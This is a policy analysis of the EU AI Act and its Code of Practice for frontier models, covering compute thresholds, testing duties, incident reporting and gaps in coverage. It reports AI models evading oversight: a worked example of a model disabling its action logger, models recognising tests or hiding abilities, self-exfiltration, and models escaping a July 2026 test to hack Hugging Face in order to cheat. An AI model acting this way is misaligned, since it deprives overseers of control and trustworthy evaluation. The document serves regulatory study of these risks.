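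A software firm pays for access to the same model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is high-risk, and the model's nerve agent advice does not affect that classification or the duties that come with it. As the tool's provider, the software firm has to manage the risk of unfair rankings, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Employers that use the tool also have duties, such as telling applicants about it. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

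The software firm can't do all of this alone, because it didn't train the model. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the model's provider will supply. A developer that gives away a software component under an open-source license doesn't need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

An employer could also have the ordinary chatbot rank its applicants without going through the software firm. Changing the chatbot's purpose may make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot company doesn't have to help the employer comply if it has clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

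The two sets of rules therefore apply independently, and each covers something the other misses. The hiring rules would apply even if the tool used a tiny model that posed no danger to anyone else, and the rules for models would apply even if nobody used the model for hiring.

### Does compute measure danger?

A compute threshold rests on the assumptions that more training makes a model more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. Developers' methods keep improving, which weakens the first assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

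At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations this year would take about 1.7 × 10^24 next year and 2.8 × 10^23 the year after. The two models above differ in compute by a factor of 14, so in about a year and a half a developer could match the larger model using only as much compute as the smaller one took. The new model would then fall below the threshold. The estimate is rough, and a rate measured across many models may not hold for every capability, but even at half that rate, the compute needed for the same capability would fall below the threshold within a few years.

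Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he credited rapid progress in algorithms and does not consider compute a sufficient sign of what a model can do.

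Kaplan's figure doesn't show that any Claude model fell outside the European rules, because 10^26 is ten times the Act's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fit Kaplan's description and still be well above the Act's threshold. The figure would matter more for a law with a threshold of 10^26, such as the one California passed in 2025. It also covers only most of the models. In the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another forum member guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26 operations. That is an outside guess, and Kaplan says public estimates have usually been too high.

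Kaplan also has data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track its progress by the model's "loss", which falls as its predictions improve. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems.

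This is better evidence against judging models by pretraining alone than against the Act's threshold, which also includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. But it shows that models that start out similar can end up with quite different abilities.

Trump's former adviser David Sacks has the opposite complaint. In November 2026, he said a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about 100 times below what leading models use and would burden smaller developers, giving richer laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). His objection applies equally to the European threshold, which is the same. Compliance costs do burden small companies more than large ones, and a fixed threshold will cover more small companies as the industry grows.

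But being far behind the leaders doesn't make a model safe. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations today could match one that would have needed 10^27 about two and a half years ago, which was more than anyone had used by then. A small developer with the best current methods could therefore build a model more capable than any that existed when the Act took effect. Many of the best methods are trade secrets, so most small developers would probably do worse.

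Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what lawmakers want it to catch. It should rise as the leading models use more compute if the aim is to watch only those models, whose abilities nobody has seen before, but fall if the aim is to catch every model that could help kill thousands of people, as such models come to take less compute to train. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favors the first aim because it compares models to the most advanced ones, though the fear of misuse is a reason to prefer the second. A single threshold can't serve both aims, but the Commission can change it without a new law.

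The best argument for using compute is that it can be measured early. A company has to plan a large training run and reserve the computers months ahead, so it usually knows before training starts that a model will cross the threshold. Nobody can test the abilities of an unfinished model as reliably. A regulator can also check compute against records and bills. Test results are harder to verify, because a company could train a model to do badly on a test, or the model could recognize the test and behave differently.

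Another problem with tests is that most AI benchmarks "saturate within years or even months", as Ho and colleagues write. The best models all reach nearly perfect scores, so their scores no longer show which is better. A law that relied on a list of benchmarks would need constant updating, just like one that relies on compute.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies use pretraining loss to set shared limits on AI development. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called this "directionally much better than just compute" because companies are learning to get more out of the same compute (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Loss reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. But Kaplan warned that limiting loss could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its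 own safety risks. Companies also measure loss on different data, so a regulator would first have to require them to use the same text.

Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures, including a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI that AI itself does. Independent evaluators inside the companies would help check these measures. The Commission can already consider test results, autonomy and tool use when it designates a model, but Annex XIII doesn't mention evading monitoring or AI's share of AI research, the two measures most relevant to loss of control.

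Compute works reasonably well for deciding which models to examine first. Even Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the most surprising new abilities will probably still come from the largest training runs. Compute is much less reliable as a sign that models below the threshold are safe. For those models, the Act relies on designation, which requires someone to notice a dangerous model and persuade the Commission before it does harm.

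### The 2026 delay

Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

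Lawmakers delayed the rules because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were late, and countries were late in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the companies. The European Commission had proposed starting the rules once the standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so companies know exactly how long they have, but the dates won't move if the standards are late again.

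Some products will have longer to comply. For example, if a company lawfully sells a hiring tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling that tool, including new copies, to private employers without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early, but many may not benefit for long because software changes so often.

The amending regulation did not change the definition of systemic risk or Articles 51 to 55, which contain the main rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

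A company with a model above the compute threshold therefore faced enforcement 16 months before a company selling hiring software will, even though the Act began with hiring software. The hiring software companies were still waiting for their standards, while the companies with the most capable models had had a Code of Practice to follow since July 2025. The earlier date doesn't mean lawmakers had come to see catastrophe as the more urgent problem.

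## What must the makers of those models do about catastrophic risk?

Companies whose models pose systemic risk must test them for dangers, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. These duties are binding, but the law describes them in only a few sentences. Most of the leading American developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that fills in the details. Companies that follow it must examine the risk that people will lose control of a model, but each company decides how much of that risk is acceptable.

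### The binding duties

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act gives providers of these models four duties. A provider must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. It must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from developing, selling or using the model. It must record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

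Article 55 doesn't specify which systemic risks a company must test for, how many days it has to report an incident, or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, was one of the nine independent experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter.

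### The steps in the Code

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for companies whose models have systemic risk. A company starts by writing a framework, its general plan for managing that risk. In the framework, the company defines risk tiers, such as a tier for models that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and describes the protections it would need at each tier. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some advance warning. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

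For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It analyzes each risk by testing the model, gathering outside information such as incident reports, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", so it may be hard to tell whether two companies agree about the same risk.

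The tests must meet the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that companies already accept. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities during a test. The standard is relative to current research, so it rises as research improves. But if nobody yet knows how to test reliably for loss of control, a company can use the best available methods and still miss the danger.

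Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add protections, and then identify, analyze and judge the risks again. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, block harmful answers or give access only to vetted customers.

The company also has to prevent theft of the model. At a minimum, its security plans must cover insiders and outside hackers comparable to a team of ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They must also cover government hackers if the company expects them. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, so the company must guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems, for example by running the model in an isolated environment.

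By the time of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a report on the model that explains why the risks are acceptable, what could make that explanation fail, and what the tests found. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

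A company must reassess a model if something undermines the case that the model is safe, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities and behavior haven't changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. One way to comply is to have executives in charge of research or products manage the risks, while another executive with no such role monitors how well they do it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

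### The four risks that companies must examine

A company that signs the chapter must examine four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are. Two are mainly about misuse. A model might help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, by letting less skilled people make weapons or by making an attack more damaging. It might also help hackers launch large and sophisticated attacks, for example on a power grid.

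Another risk is harmful manipulation, in which a model helps distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For example, a government could use chatbots to influence an election, or a model's answers could persuade an official to make a bad decision.

The remaining risk is loss of control, which Samwald and colleagues define as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." The definition sets no minimum for how long the loss lasts or how many people it harms, so it could cover brief failures as well as permanent ones.

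The Code separately lists abilities and tendencies that could create systemic risks. The abilities most relevant to loss of control include:

- evading human oversight
- recognizing a test
- planning over long periods
- operating autonomously
- copying or improving itself
- automating AI research

The relevant tendencies include pursuing aims people did not intend, seeking power, resisting changes to the model's goals, and colluding with other AI systems.

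Evidence of both a model's abilities and its tendencies matters. If a model could switch off its monitoring but never tries to, it is safe only as long as its behavior doesn't change. A model that often tries but always fails is less dangerous today, but a more capable successor with the same tendency might succeed.

These lists closely match the argument for loss of control. They also include evading oversight and automating AI research, which the Act's criteria for designating models leave out. People who doubt the argument may still see some value in the tests because the results could provide evidence that both sides lack.

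### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Each company sets its own limit on risk. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must justify how it uses these tiers and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for protections that fail. But the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, and two companies could set quite different limits if each could justify its own.

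There are good reasons not to put a number in the Code. Nobody has a reliable way to turn test results into a probability of catastrophe, and some of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 were too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk. The weakness of leaving the number out is that a company has a great deal of money at stake when it decides whether its own model is too dangerous to sell. An open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

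Tests that look purely technical also involve judgment. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. When Astra refused a task during tests of its abilities, OpenAI assumed the model could have done it and counted the refusal as a success.

The way developers count refusals can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses the other 30. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. If a risk tier starts at 50%, this choice alone determines whether the model reaches it. OpenAI's method, which counts refusals as successes, is more cautious because it is more likely to overestimate a dangerous ability than to miss it.

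Martino Lena would leave such choices to companies but make them easier to see. The AI Office would publish a list of the points where companies have to make value judgments, and each company would explain what it decided at each point. Regulators could then compare companies and challenge the ones that stand out. This would make it harder for a company to present a choice as a technical necessity, though it wouldn't set a limit on risk.

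### When outsiders must test the model

A company normally has to bring in independent evaluators before release, in addition to doing its own tests. The evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models and not depend on the company financially. The company must give them enough time and access, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days are enough for most tests.

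The company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that qualifies as a reference. The earlier model can qualify simply because it was on the market before the Code came out, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The second is when the company searches early and still can't find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

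The company chooses its evaluators. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the British government's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. That wouldn't in itself break the Code, which doesn't require companies to use any particular institute.

Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to it after release and must not retaliate against those who follow its rules for responsible disclosure. It can usually delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

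### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within a fixed number of days of learning that their model was involved in a serious incident. The same deadlines apply if they have good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

| What happened | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
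| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must then send a final report within 60 days.

Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, have no such deadline. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the company might have to reassess the model and update its report, but it wouldn't have to notify the AI Office within five days. This gap matters for loss of control, because failed attempts may be the best warning before a successful one.

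OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

### An example: a model that evades oversight

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. Testers give it 100 office tasks on a simulated network. In three of the tasks, the model switches off the program that records its actions, although nobody told it to and the task didn't require it.

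Loss of control is already on the company's list of risks, so the company can't dismiss the finding as out of scope. It must consider how the behavior could lead to harm. In a mild scenario, the model hides a mistake from a customer. In a more serious one, the company uses the model for AI research, and the model tampers with the monitoring of its successors. The company decides how many scenarios to write, and if it writes only mild ones, it will probably find only a mild risk.

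It then has to investigate what the three cases mean. The model may have treated the recording program as clutter that slowed it down, or it may have been trying to avoid oversight, and experts could disagree about which after looking at the same records. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, even a 0.6% rate would mean about 6,000 cases.

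The company also needs outside evaluators, assuming none of its earlier models behaved this way. Their testing would take four weeks at the suggested 20 business days, so the company would have to delay the release or justify a shorter test.

The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose its framework sets the limit at evasion in 10% of tests. The observed 3% and the top of the plausible range, 8.5%, are both below that. But the company must add a safety margin, for example because the model may have recognized some of the tests and behaved better. Adding one percentage point to the top of the range gives 9.5%, so the model passes, but adding two gives 10.5%, so it fails. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin and leaves the company to work out how large that is.

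If the model fails, the company must reduce the risk before releasing the model, developing it further or letting its own engineers use it, because the Code's rule on unacceptable risk covers development and use as well as release. The company might retrain the model or move the recording program to a computer that the model can't reach.

If the company retrains the model and testers find no evasion in 100 new tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because the upper limit after *n* tests with no failures is about 3/*n*. Showing that the model evades oversight in fewer than one task in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests with no evasion. Even those would prove little if the retraining had taught the model to behave well only when it recognized a test. The company must describe the limits of its safeguards in its report, and the Code gives almost the same example, that training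 against bad behavior can make it harder to detect.

The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples from the original 100 would probably include none of the three evasions. But the company must also hand over any records that strongly affect how people understand the risk, so it should include all three evasions. The company has no serious incident to report, because everything happened on a simulated network.

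OpenAI faced a related decision with GPT-6 Astra when, according to Martino Lena, it found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released Astra anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitoring. The Code lists less readable reasoning among the changes that companies might need to report to the AI Office, but it doesn't specify how much loss of readability is too much.

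### What "voluntary" means

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey Article 55. If it follows neither the Code nor an official European technical standard, it must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Under Article 55, a company is legally presumed to comply if it follows an official standard, but not if it follows the Code. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

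The main advantage of signing is that a signatory knows what the AI Office will look for, while a company with its own method has to persuade the office that the method is good enough. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories also get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines as well. The prospect of closer scrutiny gives companies a reason to sign, but Meta refused, so the US administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

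The table shows who had signed by September 2026.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | 21 companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere, IBM, Aleph Alpha and 12 others |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Most of the signatories probably don't make models capable enough for the chapter to apply, so their number is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 signatories in August 2025. The list has become a little shorter since then, but it still includes all the large developers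 that Euronews named.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Meta's Joel Kaplan said it created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Code's copyright rules were also contentious, but they can't fully explain Meta's refusal, because the company could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

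The refusal matters more if Meta has caught up with its rivals. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder and said it matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, but published no benchmarks to support this (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta hadn't said whether it would let people download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Publishing them can exempt a company from some of the Act's paperwork, but Article 55 has no exception for open models, so if Muse Wonder poses systemic risk, Meta must manage that risk whether or not it publishes the weights.

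In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accepted that companies might need time after signing the Code to put all the measures in place, particularly those on cybersecurity. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission could enforce the rules, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

### How the drafts changed

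The Code became shorter as companies, campaigners and researchers commented on the drafts. The *Commitments Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with 10 in the final version. Some commitments may have been merged, so the reduction doesn't show that the duties became weaker. The third draft also strengthened the reporting duties instead of setting numerical performance targets, which helps explain why the final Code requires companies to explain so much but sets few fixed limits.

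The sharpest dispute was about which risks every company should have to examine. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a list that companies could choose to consider. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had welcomed the first draft, objected that the third made "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" permanent while weakening transparency (Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025)).

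The final Code partly reversed this change. Companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and threats to privacy and free expression, when they look for systemic risks beyond the required four. But the Code requires them to manage such a risk only if they conclude that it is systemic, which means it must be specific to the most capable models. A company could argue that discrimination isn't specific to them, since much simpler software can also discriminate. It can't use that argument to skip loss of control, which every signatory must examine.

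## What do the Act's rules leave out?

People who fear an AI catastrophe tend to want a law that requires approval before companies train or release powerful models, covers models that companies use only internally, sets a limit on risk that companies don't choose themselves, lets officials halt dangerous development, makes companies pay for harm, and applies to foreign and military AI. The AI Act partly meets three of these six demands and fully meets none. It covers some internal use, allows the Commission to take a model off the European market, and binds foreign companies that sell there. Other critics think the rules on systemic risk already go too far and make European companies pay to prevent speculative dangers.

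### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) says the models did it to cheat on the test, and that one of them was Sol, OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

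If the Act is meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, it should cover a case like this. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because it generally exempts testing before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that a company counts as a "provider" only if it puts a model on the market. Together, these provisions seem to leave a company with no duties for a model it is still testing.

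The Commission reads the Act more broadly. In guidelines quoted by PPC Land, it says a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". The duties then apply through all later development, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Article 55 of the Act gives this reading some support, because it requires providers to manage risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would make little sense if the duties began only at release.

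The two readings mostly concern different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Commission expects the developer of a model that eventually goes on sale in Europe to have managed the risks from the start of training, but if a model never goes on sale, there may be no provider and therefore no duties. Whether a company had duties during a test in July could depend on whether it releases the model in December. A company that plans a release can't safely wait to see whether the duties apply, because it must notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the compute threshold.

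The Commission also treats all versions that a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If a company sells one version as a chatbot and turns another into a research agent that only its staff can use, the agent belongs to a model already on the market, so the company must manage its risks. This reasoning doesn't apply if the company trains the agent from scratch. Sol is therefore the easier case, provided it was on sale in Europe when OpenAI ran the test. The research model is harder because outsiders would have to know which training run it came from.

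The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's test became one when the models reached Hugging Face's live systems. But the Act defines such a test as a way to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and breaking into Hugging Face was not the models' intended purpose.

### Models that never leave the company

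Internal deployment means that a company uses its own model before releasing it, or without releasing it at all. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and METR estimated in 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Pistillo (2025), includes both figures and also cites OpenAI's goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a model doing AI research tampered with its successors, the tampering would probably happen inside the company, before any customer had used the model.

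Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers such models, but sets out an argument that it often does:

- The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU.
- A model is of little use to a company's staff without tools, such as the ability to run code, so a company will normally build an internal model into a system.
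- Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

If all three steps hold, the duties for models apply even though no customer has used the model. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act could then apply to a company's less capable internal AI but not to its most capable AI.

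Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil therefore tells clients that the Act generally doesn't apply to a model they use only internally, unless that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights. The European Commission says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market "at least" in those two cases, so it may count in others too.

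This test is hard to apply to AI research. A model that writes the code for a company's next product is arguably essential to providing that product, but one that explores ideas which may never lead to a product arguably isn't. The first step also requires use in the EU, so a company might avoid the Act by keeping a model away from its European offices, although Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in Europe used the research that the model produced.

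| Model | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| An internal version of a model already on sale in Europe | Yes, on the Commission's reading, if both come from the same pre-training run |
| A new model in testing that later goes on sale | Yes, on the Commission's reading; Article 2(8) gives the company an argument against |
| A model used only internally but essential to a product sold in Europe | Yes, according to both the Commission and Weil |
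| A model used only internally for AI research | Disputed; Pistillo gives arguments that it often is, Weil's general answer is no |
| A model built and used solely for scientific research | No |

The research exemption in the last row is narrower than it looks. The Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats product development as a separate category. By analogy, a deliberately flawed model that researchers build to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps a company use its chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo concedes that the analogy is uncertain, since some pure science, such as research at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous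 scale.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) interprets the Act as excluding models that companies use only for internal research, and calls this "a crucial gap for loss-of-control scenarios". The best defense of this exemption is that it avoids discouraging companies from testing models before release, which people who fear catastrophe want them to do. A company that could be fined for what happens in a test may run fewer tests, or easier ones. Without the exemption, university researchers would also face paperwork for experiments that endanger nobody.

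That defense works better for contained experiments than for internal deployment. A company that has given a model access to its code and computers for months is using the model, not just testing it. Lawmakers could protect research and still cover such use, for example by limiting the exemption to work in a secure environment, as chemicals law does by requiring controlled conditions. California's 2025 law already explicitly mentions internal use.

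The Act's scope is still uncertain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the July breach and similar incidents at Anthropic, which the Commission is investigating, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that escape testing.

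The duty to report serious incidents is also uncertain. Herbosch considers the July breach reportable, and the Commission counts cyberattacks as serious incidents, but the Act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

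### Approval before training or release

Under the Act, no one needs the Commission's permission to train or release a model. The rules are stricter for some less capable AI, such as surgical robots, which an outside body must check before a company can sell them.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a surgical robot has a known job, and inspectors can check whether it cuts in the right place and stops when it should. No existing test could show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so approval might mean only that the model had passed the tests available at the time. Approval might also give the public more confidence than the evidence justified.

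An approval system would also need many more officials. According to Stan, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began. If approvals took months, large companies could wait more easily than small ones. Approval before release would not have prevented the July breach, which happened during a test. Only approval before training or internal use could have applied.

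Supporters of approval can answer that the tests don't have to be perfect. For example, officials could refuse permission to a company that had no secure place to run its tests, without predicting what the model would do. The Act's early notice gives the Commission time to ask about such precautions, and the Commission encourages companies to work with it informally during training. But a company that gives a poor answer can still go ahead with training.

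### An outside limit on risk

AI Frontiers contrasts AI companies, which set their own limits on catastrophic risk, with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single plane would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

Engineers check this by calculation, since nobody can fly a new plane for a billion hours first. They know from experience how often each part fails, and they can work out how often several would fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. AI developers have no such failure rates, and their safeguards may not be independent, since a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the next. A legal limit of one in a million would therefore give companies a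 target but no good way to show they had met it. AI Frontiers also accepts that regulators can't yet set limits for every risk.

However, a company that judges its own risk has the same trouble measuring it, and also has a reason to find it low. METR examined one such judgment in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting on aims that people didn't intend. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

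METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the risk. But METR thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If that is correct, a more capable model could pose a greater risk even if Anthropic is just as careful. METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, so outside review doesn't fully solve the problem.

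The review gives some support to both sides. Anthropic let a critic examine its work and publish an unflattering verdict, so self-assessment doesn't have to be secret. But METR saw examples that readers of the report's public version could not, and these examples suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

Regulators could check companies' claims without setting their own limit on risk. Uuk describes an open letter urging EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify what companies report, including their compute use and test results. Verification is probably more useful for now than a maximum probability, because officials can check whether a test took place and what it found. Each company would still decide how much risk to accept.

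### Stopping development

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. None of these powers expressly covers stopping a training run, and the Act contains no bans or pauses like those some members of Congress have proposed.

According to Huxiu, safety experts who investigated the July breach found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. If the Commission learned of something similar today in a model that wasn't yet on sale, it would have nothing to withdraw. It might argue that a pause in training is a way of reducing risk. But before it could ask for one, it would have to evaluate the model and find a serious, well-supported concern, and training might be over by then.

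The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. AI Frontiers doubts that this is enough, because many leading AI companies already spend far more than they earn and might treat a fine as one more cost.

A power to halt training would have its own problems. Strange behavior during a test is common and usually has a harmless explanation, so officials who stopped every suspicious run would often be wrong. An American company training a model in the United States might also ignore an order from Brussels, and the US government might support the company. The EU's real leverage is access to its market, so a sales ban is more realistic than a halt to training, though less useful against a danger that arises before a model is on sale.

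### Paying for harm

The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation from the makers of dangerous models. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which covers software, applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets people, but not companies, claim for deaths, injuries and some damage to property. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary national law.

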